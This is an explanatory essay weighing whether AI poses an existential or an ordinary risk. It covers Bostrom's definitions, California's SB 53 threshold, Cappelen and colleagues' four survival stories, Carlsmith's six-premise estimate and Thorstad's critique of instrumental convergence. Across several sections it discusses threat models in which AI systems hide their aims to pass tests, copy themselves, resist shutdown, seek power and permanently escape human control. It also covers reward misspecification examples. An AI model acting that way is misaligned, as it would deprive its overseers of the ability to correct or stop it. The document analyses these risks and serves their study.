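# Is AI an existential risk or an ordinary one? How the answer depends on timelines and early choices

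## What existential, catastrophic and ordinary risk mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Researchers, executives and governments disagree about how seriously to take it. Some think sufficiently capable AI could end human control over the future, leaving no chance to correct the mistake. Others compare AI to aviation, electricity and the chemical industry, which killed people while engineers and regulators learned to make them safer. Much of this disagreement is about evidence, but a good part of it arises because people use the same words for different things.

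On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the best-known claim on the subject, the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. According to the statement, mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics replied that such companies profit when the public thinks their products are powerful enough to be dangerous, and that known harms deserve the attention instead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, said that societies can manage several risks at once. Neither the signatories' eminence nor their possible motives settle whether the statement is true, and judging it requires defining some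 terms.

### The AI terms

Most of the argument concerns systems more capable than those of 2023. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a predicted date means little without the forecaster's definition. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

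In this debate, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. For example, a forecaster might give a 20 percent chance that it arrives by 2030, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 10 percent chance that it never does (these figures are invented). Stating the probabilities lets other people check and dispute the forecast, which a slogan such as "AGI by 2035" does not.

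Misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misalignment from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, and from systemic risk, which arises from the way AI spreads through economies and politics without anyone intending the result. A terrorist who gets a chatbot's help with a pathogen is misusing a system that may be working exactly as designed. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an example of misalignment that is still used. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The scenario is extreme, but the designers made an ordinary mistake when they gave the machine a subgoal as if it were the only thing that mattered.

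### Existential catastrophe

The same paper supplied the definition that later writers built on. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He arrived at this definition by grading risks by scope and intensity. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity is endurable if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if the harm destroys or irreversibly cripples them. Existential risks are both global and terminal. The other combinations cover lesser risks. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a death is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable.

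*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) later extended the scale of scope to cover future generations and reserved the word "existential" for crushing harm to all or almost all of them. It listed four ways this could happen. Humanity might go extinct early. It might survive but stagnate permanently, for instance after a collapse from which it never recovers. It might reach the full technological powers open to it, but in a form that is dismally and irremediably flawed. Or it might reach them with good prospects and later ruin those prospects. The 2023 statement mentions only extinction.

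Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and describes losing that potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. He gives three cases, which are easier to remember than Bostrom's four: a world without humans, a world whose civilization has collapsed beyond recovery, and a world with civilization intact but stuck in a terrible form. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post written for the group Convergence Analysis, points out that by "humanity" Ord did not mean to exclude the value of other animals, the environment or whatever may succeed *Homo sapiens*.

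For the question of AI, the most useful definition of an existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Extinction alone is too narrow because it leaves out permanent dystopia and permanent collapse. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also rejects that definition, in part because the species is bound to end at some point, and what would matter is a premature end. The definition used here counts human extinction as a catastrophe whatever comes after it, which makes it stricter than Bostrom's. He counts any Earth-originating intelligent life as "humanity", so a flourishing civilization of machines that had outlived us need not be a catastrophe in his sense.

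All these definitions depend mainly on permanence, and a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, shows why. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. At today's population, about 80 million people would survive the first war and could in time rebuild. The second war would also prevent every later generation from existing, on a planet that stays habitable for perhaps another billion years.

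*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's scheme puts genocide and mass suffering in a lesser category by definition. This is a fair warning about how people may use the scheme, but Bostrom himself describes a conventional world war or a decade of Nazi-style rule as extremely horrible, and says that calling a risk endurable does not mean calling it acceptable. His categories sort harms by whether humanity can recover from them, not by how much suffering they cause.

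### Global catastrophe and ordinary risk

A global catastrophe, one step below an existential one, is very large worldwide harm from which humanity can still recover. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at roughly 10 percent of the world's population affected, and give the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as historical examples. The figure is best read loosely, because the 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million of some 1.8 billion people, or about 3 to 6 percent, and meets the threshold only if "affected" includes people who fell ill and survived.

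Ordinary technological risk is harm that is bounded and recoverable. Examples include car crashes, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the Bhopal chemical leak. Bostrom lists the last two among the disasters that shaped how people deal with danger. Such harms are ordinary, however severe, because society can see what happened, limit the damage, and change the design or the rules. Bostrom argues for a separate category because this approach cannot work when there is no chance to recover from the first failure.

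### Three tests for sorting a harm

These definitions reduce to three tests. Reach is the number of people a harm affects, including people not yet born. Recovery is whether humanity could return to something like its earlier prospects. Learning is whether anyone would be left who could understand the failure and act on the lesson. Recovery and learning usually go together. Under a permanent dictatorship, people might understand what had gone wrong but be unable to change it, and this would fail the learning test because they could not act on the lesson.

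| Harm | Reach | Recovery | Learning | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives bad medical advice | One patient, or many if the fault repeats | Yes for society, perhaps not for the patient | Developers, doctors and courts can trace and correct the fault | Ordinary |
| An attack on a power grid | A region or a country | Yes, once engineers restore supply | Utilities can repair the weakness | Ordinary in most versions |
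| An engineered pandemic | Possibly everyone alive | Likely, if enough people and institutions survive | Survivors can prepare for the next one | Global catastrophe, existential at the extreme |
| Permanent loss of human control over AI | Everyone alive and all later generations | None | People may see the mistake but cannot undo it | Existential, if it drastically narrows humanity's future |

The chatbot is clearly an ordinary risk, even when a patient dies. The classification of the grid attack depends on its scale. A regional blackout is a local harm, but Grey and Segerie count AI-written malware that cripples a nation's critical infrastructure as a catastrophic risk. Long, simultaneous failures in many countries could cross the threshold for global harm.

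The pandemic is harder to classify because it could be either catastrophic or existential. Bostrom listed an engineered pathogen as a possible route to extinction. The danger he described was a disease with long latency and high mortality, which carriers would spread widely before anyone noticed it. He also cited an accident in which Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. That virus does not affect humans, and high mortality in laboratory mice does not show that a pathogen could kill every person, including those on isolated islands. An engineered pandemic is more likely to be a global catastrophe, and anyone who calls it existential needs to explain why no group would survive and rebuild.

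Loss of control is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. If an AI system escapes its developer's supervision for a week and engineers then shut it down, that is an incident they can learn from. People who call it a small existential catastrophe confuse a possible early sign with the catastrophe itself. The opposite mistake is to assume that a catastrophe must be a single dramatic event. Harms that add up gradually are hard to classify using these tests because no single failure marks the point of no return.

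### Where the law draws the line

Legislators use "catastrophic" for something far smaller than a global catastrophe. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, was the first American state law to require standardized safety disclosures from developers of frontier models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes property losses above $1 billion. People often shorten this to "50 deaths", but the number must exceed 50, and serious injuries also count.

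The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute excludes information already publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

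The four examples rank differently under this definition. Bad medical advice does not qualify, however many patients it injures, because it matches none of the listed conduct. A grid attack qualifies if the model carried it out unsupervised and the damage is large enough, but an attack that human hackers steered throughout would not obviously qualify. An engineered pandemic qualifies if the model gave expert-level help. Loss of control qualifies even at a tiny fraction of the existential scale, and it does not have to last.

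Other states have copied California's number. New York's original law of December 2025 referred to "critical harm" to 100 or more people, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that a March 2026 amendment replaced this with California's definition. In June 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill whose wording Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical. New York's amendment aligned its law with California's and was not based on new evidence about how much harm counts as catastrophic.

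A low threshold makes sense for a law because an incident with 60 casualties leaves witnesses and a company to question, whereas no regulator could investigate an existential catastrophe afterwards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the aim of the California law as producing evidence about AI risks, so that legislators need neither act blindly now nor wait until it is too late. But ten percent of today's world population is about 800 million people, 16 million times the statutory figure of 50. When a company reports on "catastrophic risk" under these laws, it is using the lower threshold, and a reader who takes the phrase to mean the end of civilization will misjudge both the company and the law.

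### Kind, likelihood and policy

Debates about AI mix three questions: what kind of harm is possible, how likely it is, and what anyone should do about it. A risk can be existential even if it is very unlikely. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which some people involved worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but he counts it as an existential risk at the time because a risk depends on what people can know when they decide.

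Low estimates need care because the analysis behind them may be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious error. If it does contain one, the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The overall probability is then about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error. Bostrom makes this argument in general form. It is a good reason to distrust very small estimates, but it doesn't show that any particular probability is large.

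Choosing a policy takes more than knowing the kind of risk and how likely it is. Bostrom argues that the stakes make even tiny reductions in risk worth a great deal. If a billion people can live on Earth for a billion years, at least 10^16 future lives of normal length are possible, and cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives in expectation. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. Many people reject those assumptions. They can still care about the risk, because cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth 80 million lives in expectation among people alive today. Neither calculation shows whether a proposed measure would work or what it would cost. Two people who agree on the probability may therefore disagree about a pause in development,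 and someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched may support California's reporting rules because an incident with 60 casualties is bad enough to justify them.

On these questions, the 2023 statement is definite about the kind of harm, extinction, but gives no probability. It calls for AI risk to be a priority without proposing any specific measure, which helps explain how people with very different plans could all sign it. The two dangers it uses as comparisons, pandemics and nuclear war, would be global catastrophes in most versions and existential only in the worst. If a critic disputes the likelihood of extinction by pointing out that AI has caused no disaster on that scale, a supporter who replies that extinction would be irreversible is describing the kind of harm and hasn't addressed its likelihood.

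## Testing the argument that AI could end human control

The 2023 statement warned of extinction without explaining how AI could cause it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument that AI will destroy humanity to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think at least one premise is false. The three philosophers describe four ways humanity could survive, which they call survival stories, and ask how believable each is.

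They use "destroy" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They leave out a world where AI systems govern but people still run their private lives. Under the previous section's definition, that world could also count as an existential catastrophe. They consider the next few thousand years, a far longer period than most forecasts of AI risk cover.

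### The four survival stories

A technical plateau is a scenario in which researchers never build AI capable of destroying humanity because the science is too hard. One argument for it is that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, such as learning, planning and using language, so "more intelligent than humans" may have no clear meaning. Cappelen and colleagues respond with Bostrom's example of a being that has ordinary human thoughts but runs a trillion times faster. They add that the danger doesn't require superintelligence, because millions of human-level systems controlling weapons and much of the economy could threaten humanity by their numbers. Others doubt that current methods will go far enough, since language models may never learn to plan, however large they get, or developers may run out of human writing to train them on. Those doubts apply to the next few decades, but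 the plateau has to last for millennia. It also has to rule out any AI that would let a terrorist group destroy humanity.

In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research into more powerful AI and keeps the ban in place. The ban could cover systems above a certain level, all machine learning or even programming itself. Governments could enforce it by monitoring the scarce chips that developers need to train large models. For the ban to work, decision-makers would have to agree that the danger is extreme, give up the benefits and trust their rivals to stop too. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet, because a developer who carried on would keep the rewards but share the risk with everyone else.

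Accidents might persuade them. Small accidents are likely but change few minds. An accident huge enough to change minds is less likely, and it could leave too few people to enforce anything. The accident would also have to be clearly caused by the AI and hard to prevent with a small design change. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and keep getting bigger. None of the precedents Cappelen and colleagues cite has held back a technology for a thousand years.

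This leads them to the uncomfortable point that safety research could backfire by preventing an accident that would have prompted a ban. Suppose a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Nobody then sees a reason for a ban, and in 2040 a stronger system defeats the device and destroys humanity. They suggest that supporters of a ban should plan how to use an accident or near miss when one comes, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

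An AI can be aligned without sharing human values, as long as it has no reason to destroy us. A system that cared only about obscure mathematics would qualify, and so would one that left for outer space. But companies have little use for such systems and would go on building AI workers that advance the company's interests over long periods, often at other people's expense. Even a system with harmless aims would need energy and hardware, and might resist people who tried to control it. Cappelen and colleagues also distrust the best-known training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. This makes models easier to use, but may not give them aims that hold up in situations the raters never saw.

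Oversight means that dangerous AI exists but people reliably detect and disable it. The proposed tools include a shutdown switch and lie detectors, which compare a model's statements with its internal representation of what is true. Each tool depends on something fallible, such as an operator who may be inattentive, and small risks add up. If oversight left a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction every year, an invented figure, the total risk would be about 5 percent over 50 years and 63 percent over 1,000 years. If the yearly risk instead halved every ten years, the total would stay below 2 percent however long humanity lasted. The long-term risk therefore depends on whether safety methods improve faster than the systems they control. Cappelen and colleagues expect repeated setbacks, because AI will sometimes gain new abilities before people can control them, and because developers with a safe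 system are tempted to make it more powerful. These are good reasons to expect the yearly risk to rise at times, but it could still fall over the long run.

### From stories to a probability

The four stories work like layers of protection, any one of which is enough. The chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail:

P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

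Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people. The middle columns give the chance that each layer holds if the earlier ones have failed.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
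| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, and so puts the chance of destruction 6,561 times as high. The paper mistakenly describes this as a gap in the chance of survival, which is 34 percent for the pessimist and 99.99 percent for the optimist. It also gives a 24 to 81 percent chance of destruction for someone who thinks each layer has a 5 to 25 percent chance of holding, but the lower figure should be 32 percent.

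Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 percent, and that anyone who denies this must be unreasonably confident. Their arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion. Someone who gives each of the four layers of safety a 70 percent chance of working, which is hardly extreme confidence, arrives at a risk of 0.8 percent. Cappelen and colleagues also note that someone who puts the chance of a plateau at 80 percent must be at least 75 percent confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk to 5 percent. Giving alignment and oversight independent 50 percent chances of working is enough to reach 75 percent.

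A better defense of their conclusion is that the layers may fail together. If the world could not agree on a ban because developers were racing each other, those developers would probably skimp on alignment and oversight too. The figures for the later layers should then be lower than if the layers were independent, which makes 70 percent for every layer harder to justify.

### Carlsmith's six premises

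People disagree about several separate parts of the claim that powerful AI will destroy humanity. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) breaks the claim into steps and gives each a probability. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and considered only the risk from misaligned AI by 2070, not deliberate misuse.

His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Power-seeking here means gaining resources, access or influence because these are useful for almost any aim.

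Carlsmith bases his 65 percent estimate for feasibility on his own forecast of AI progress. He expects strong incentives to build such systems because planning is useful in many jobs. His main reason for doubt is that collections of specialized programs might do the same work without planning.

The next premise is that systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive enough to deploy. Developers do not directly choose the aims a system learns in training, and a system might hide its aims to pass a test. On the other hand, penalizing visible power-seeking during training may help a great deal, developers will be watching for deception, and lawsuits and regulation discourage reckless releases. Carlsmith gives the premise a 40 percent probability.

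The power-seeking premise requires such systems to cause more than $1 trillion of damage together, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gives it 65 percent because he expects less responsible developers to take the risk and others to follow to avoid falling behind. He doesn't go higher partly because he expects smaller failures first, and people may respond to them. Going from $1 trillion of damage to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone is a very large step, and he gives it 40 percent. He is 95 percent sure that this outcome would be an existential catastrophe, leaving 5 percent for the possibility that the AI systems would create a good future without us.

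Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 percent. The table shows how the result changes when the probabilities are changed one at a time.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Result if 20 points lower | Result if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
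| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 2.6% | 12.8% |
| Power-seeking: some cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment: nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 2.6% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe: this ruins humanity's prospects | 95% | 4.1% | 5.4% |

Halving the probability of any premise halves the final estimate, but the premises differ in how far their probabilities can rise. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment have the lowest starting probabilities, so raising them can increase the estimate most. If both were certain, the estimate would be 32 percent. Raising feasibility from 65 to 95 percent, as someone who expects powerful AI soon might do, gives only 7.5 percent if nothing else changes. People who agree on when powerful AI will arrive can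 therefore still disagree widely about the risk.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. The note gives no new figures for the premises, but doubling the probability that alignment is difficult to 80 percent would raise the estimate that much, as would raising both of the 40 percent figures to about 57 percent. He had never claimed much precision. Low and high values for the premises gave him estimates from about 1 to 40 percent, and he said his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent partly "depending on my mood".

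### Does multiplying many steps push the answer down?

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, thought 5 percent was far too low. In the comments on Carlsmith's post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he asked what the world would have to look like for Carlsmith to be less than 95 percent confident that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070. He suspected that the method was at fault, and pointed to what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

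People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so every added step tends to lower the product. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50 percent to every question would get 6.25 percent from the four survival stories and 1.6 percent from Carlsmith's six premises. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* noted that if a forecaster adds ten irrelevant factors that are practically certain but gives each only 99 percent, the product falls to about 90 percent. The effect on Carlsmith's result could be larger, because most of his premises are far from certain. If his first five probabilities should each be a tenth higher (71.5 percent instead of 65, for example), the result is 8.3 percent.

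People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. If misaligned AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, warnings have failed to stop it, so further failure is more likely than it seems today. The catastrophe could also happen even if one premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

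Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for other paths to catastrophe. In his reply to Bensinger, he said that the other paths he could think of made up no more than half of the total risk, which would put the total at about 10 percent at most. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. As he admits, this is weak evidence, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

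His better reply is that some events do require many things to happen, and a one-step forecast still depends on them even if it doesn't list them. Another commenter noted that good forecasters of world politics often break questions into steps, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Listing many separate routes to disaster can mislead in the opposite direction, because a long list makes disaster seem likely even if every route is improbable.

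The objection is a fair reason to think that 5 percent was somewhat low given Carlsmith's own opinions, but the corrections here raise it only to 8 or 10 percent. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not has to disagree with him about particular premises, most obviously alignment difficulty and disempowerment.

### Why AI might differ from earlier technologies

A damaged nuclear reactor can poison a region for decades, but the contamination does not react to the people cleaning it up, whereas an AI system that makes plans might react to efforts to control it. Carlsmith treats this as the main difference between losing control of AI and an ordinary industrial accident. A capable system could work against engineers by copying itself, hiding what it was doing, or paying or persuading people to help it.

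Some writers support this argument by comparing humans to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no part in designing humans, whereas people decide a good deal about how AI develops.

Unlike a reactor, AI can also help build its successor. A system good at programming and research can improve the next generation of AI, which may then do the same work faster. Cappelen and colleagues think this could lead to exponential growth in ability. Carlsmith regards the speed as an open question, and some of the work depends on laboratories and physical experiments that take time. Faster progress would leave people less time to learn from one failure before stronger systems arrive.

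The last difference is that a first failure may be final, which was Bostrom's reason for putting existential risks in a separate category. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this point to superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that developers can test safety methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but the methods have to work on the first system strong enough to do so. Good results on the weaker systems are limited evidence, because a system that plans ahead might behave well only while people can still correct it.

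For this to be right, the first dangerous system must differ from the tested ones in some way that matters, and its failure must be total. Carlsmith takes neither for granted. He thinks failures could plausibly worsen gradually, with AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure before people contain them. Humanity would then have many tries before facing a failure it could not recover from. The earlier failures might lead to recalls, new laws or international bans. Accidents have reduced the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950.

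Developers could still waste those early tries. Safer methods may cost more, so competitors skip them. Misaligned systems may go unnoticed and keep cooperating until some other crisis makes stopping advantageous. Fast progress makes both problems worse. The argument that there is no second try is therefore strongest if AI takes over most of AI research, and much weaker if progress is as gradual as those who call AI a normal technology expect.

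### Would most aims lead to power-seeking?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a misaligned system would seek power whatever its aims. The usual defense of this assumption is instrumental convergence, which Bostrom set out in a 2012 paper. Some things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, help with almost any goal in almost any situation, so Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The superintelligence in his calculating-device example gathered resources only because it needed them, not out of hostility to people.

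Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this reasoning conflates three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve their goals. A stronger claim is that agents will pursue power. The argument for existential risk requires the strongest claim, that many agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, almost nobody wants to rule the world, although doing so would help with many goals.

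A supporter can answer that AI systems will lack such scruples because training gives them the wrong aims. Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But an AI can be misaligned and still harmless, for example if it values green tea a little too highly. To endanger humanity, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else that disempowerment hardly counted.

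Thorstad thinks that language models are less prone to such errors because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. The model answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. It recognized a bad plan when a user described one, but this is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do during a long task. Thorstad also notes that a system with dangerous aims would have good reason to hide them. Real incidents, discussed in a later section, are better evidence than a conversation.

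### The mathematical version

Other researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal case. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. Their model is a set of states, each with a reward, through which an agent moves. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards, V\*(*s*) is the value of the best plan starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state has more power if an agent there could expect to do well under many different goals.

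Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with four places, where it can move freely or stay put. Each place, like shutdown, has a random reward between 0 and 1, and a state's power is the average of the best reward the agent can reach from it. Shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of one random number. The room has a power of 0.8, the average of the highest of four, because the agent can go to the best place and stay there. If the five final outcomes are ranked at random, shutdown comes first only one time in five. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one state offers all the options of another and more, it has at least as much power under most ways of reshuffling the rewards. They infer that such agents would tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that the agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

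One of Thorstad's three objections is that disempowering humanity goes far beyond avoiding shutdown, and the theorem does not show that an agent that does one would do the other. An agent devoted to saving whales also seeks power in this mathematical sense, because it wants to be in a good position to save them.

He also shows that the result depends on how the modeler draws the diagram. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave. In the simple example above, nine such states would raise the power of choosing Dreamland from 0.5 to 0.9, and most goals would then favor Dreamland over the room. Supporters of the theorem could accept this, but it would imply that adding harmless states is an easy way to make AI safe. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same,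 but then counting states doesn't predict behavior, which undermines the original result too.

His third objection is, I think we can say, the most damaging, because it concerns the reshuffling itself.

The theorem counts the goals that an agent could have in principle, but the risk depends on the goals that training produces, and training does not produce goals at random. Thorstad, for example, prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he nearly became one, because his upbringing did not shape his values at random.

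### The best reply to Thorstad

These objections seriously weaken the idea that power-seeking follows from intelligence alone. They weaken Carlsmith's argument less, because it requires less than Thorstad's strongest claim. It requires only that some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, and Carlsmith counts their combined effects. No single system has to aim to rule the world if many systems each take a little more control than people intended and nobody can take it back.

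There are also reasons to expect conflict even if AI goals are not random. As Cappelen and colleagues argue, companies will train AI workers to pursue long-term success against competitors. Such training selects for persistence and winning. They also argue that people will try to keep control of systems that work better without interference.

Thorstad's appeal to moral understanding also has a gap, because knowing what people value is different from acting on it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would not make it try to win or to reduce poverty, even after it had learned what people mean by "good". Modern language models learn from human writing and human judgments, so they may well acquire decent aims along with the understanding. Whether they do depends on their training and can't be determined from Bostrom's thesis or Turner's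 theorem.

A reader persuaded by Thorstad can lower the probabilities in Carlsmith's calculation. Halving those for alignment difficulty and power-seeking, to 20 and 32.5 percent, reduces the result from 5.1 to 1.3 percent. Thorstad's paper gives good grounds for some reduction but does not show that the risk is negligible. He claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish their conclusion.

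### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to treat a premise as certain, as in phrases such as "once AI is smarter than us", which present a forecast as a given. Someone who assumes Carlsmith's first four premises without arguing for them, and keeps his probabilities for the rest, gets 38 percent, more than seven times his result.

Another mistake is to read human intent into the word "seek". This leads some people to imagine a machine that hates us, and others to dismiss the argument because a program has no desires. A chess program seeks control of the center of the board without feeling anything. One way to check an argument for this mistake is to replace "seeks power" with "chooses actions that increase its resources or keep it running". If the argument no longer works, it depended on the human meaning of the word.

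People also compare probabilities of different events. Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years and include some forms of misuse, while Carlsmith stops at 2070 and counts only misaligned AI. An estimate of "P(doom)", the popular name for the chance that AI destroys humanity, means little without a date and a definition of doom.

Finally, both sides sometimes mistake a gap in the other side's case for evidence for their own. Refuting the power-seeking theorem removes one reason for worry but does not show that AI is safe. Cappelen and colleagues want skeptics to explain how humanity will survive. This is a useful exercise, but a skeptic's inability to say which of the four layers will hold does not show that all of them will fail.

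## Testing the argument that AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is one of the fullest answers to the argument for existential risk. In it, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, though not a minor one, whose effects depend on the people and institutions that use it. They think it is a mistake to treat AI as a new species deciding its own future.

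They describe this as their median expectation and give no probabilities, so someone could agree with them about the most likely future and still accept the 5 percent risk that Carlsmith started with. To lower that figure, they would have to show that the bad outcomes are very unlikely, not just less likely than the normal one.

### Why AI spreads more slowly than it improves

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the spread of those products through the economy. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

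Different factors limit the speed of each stage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road kill people. Hospitals have also learned to be careful. A sepsis prediction tool sold by the medical software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

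Even fast adopters may not replace people. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016.

The main reply comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI overtaking humans within a few years. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most eager users, rather than the most cautious, set the pace of AI adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Most of these doctors and legal professionals did not wait for their employers to approve a system.

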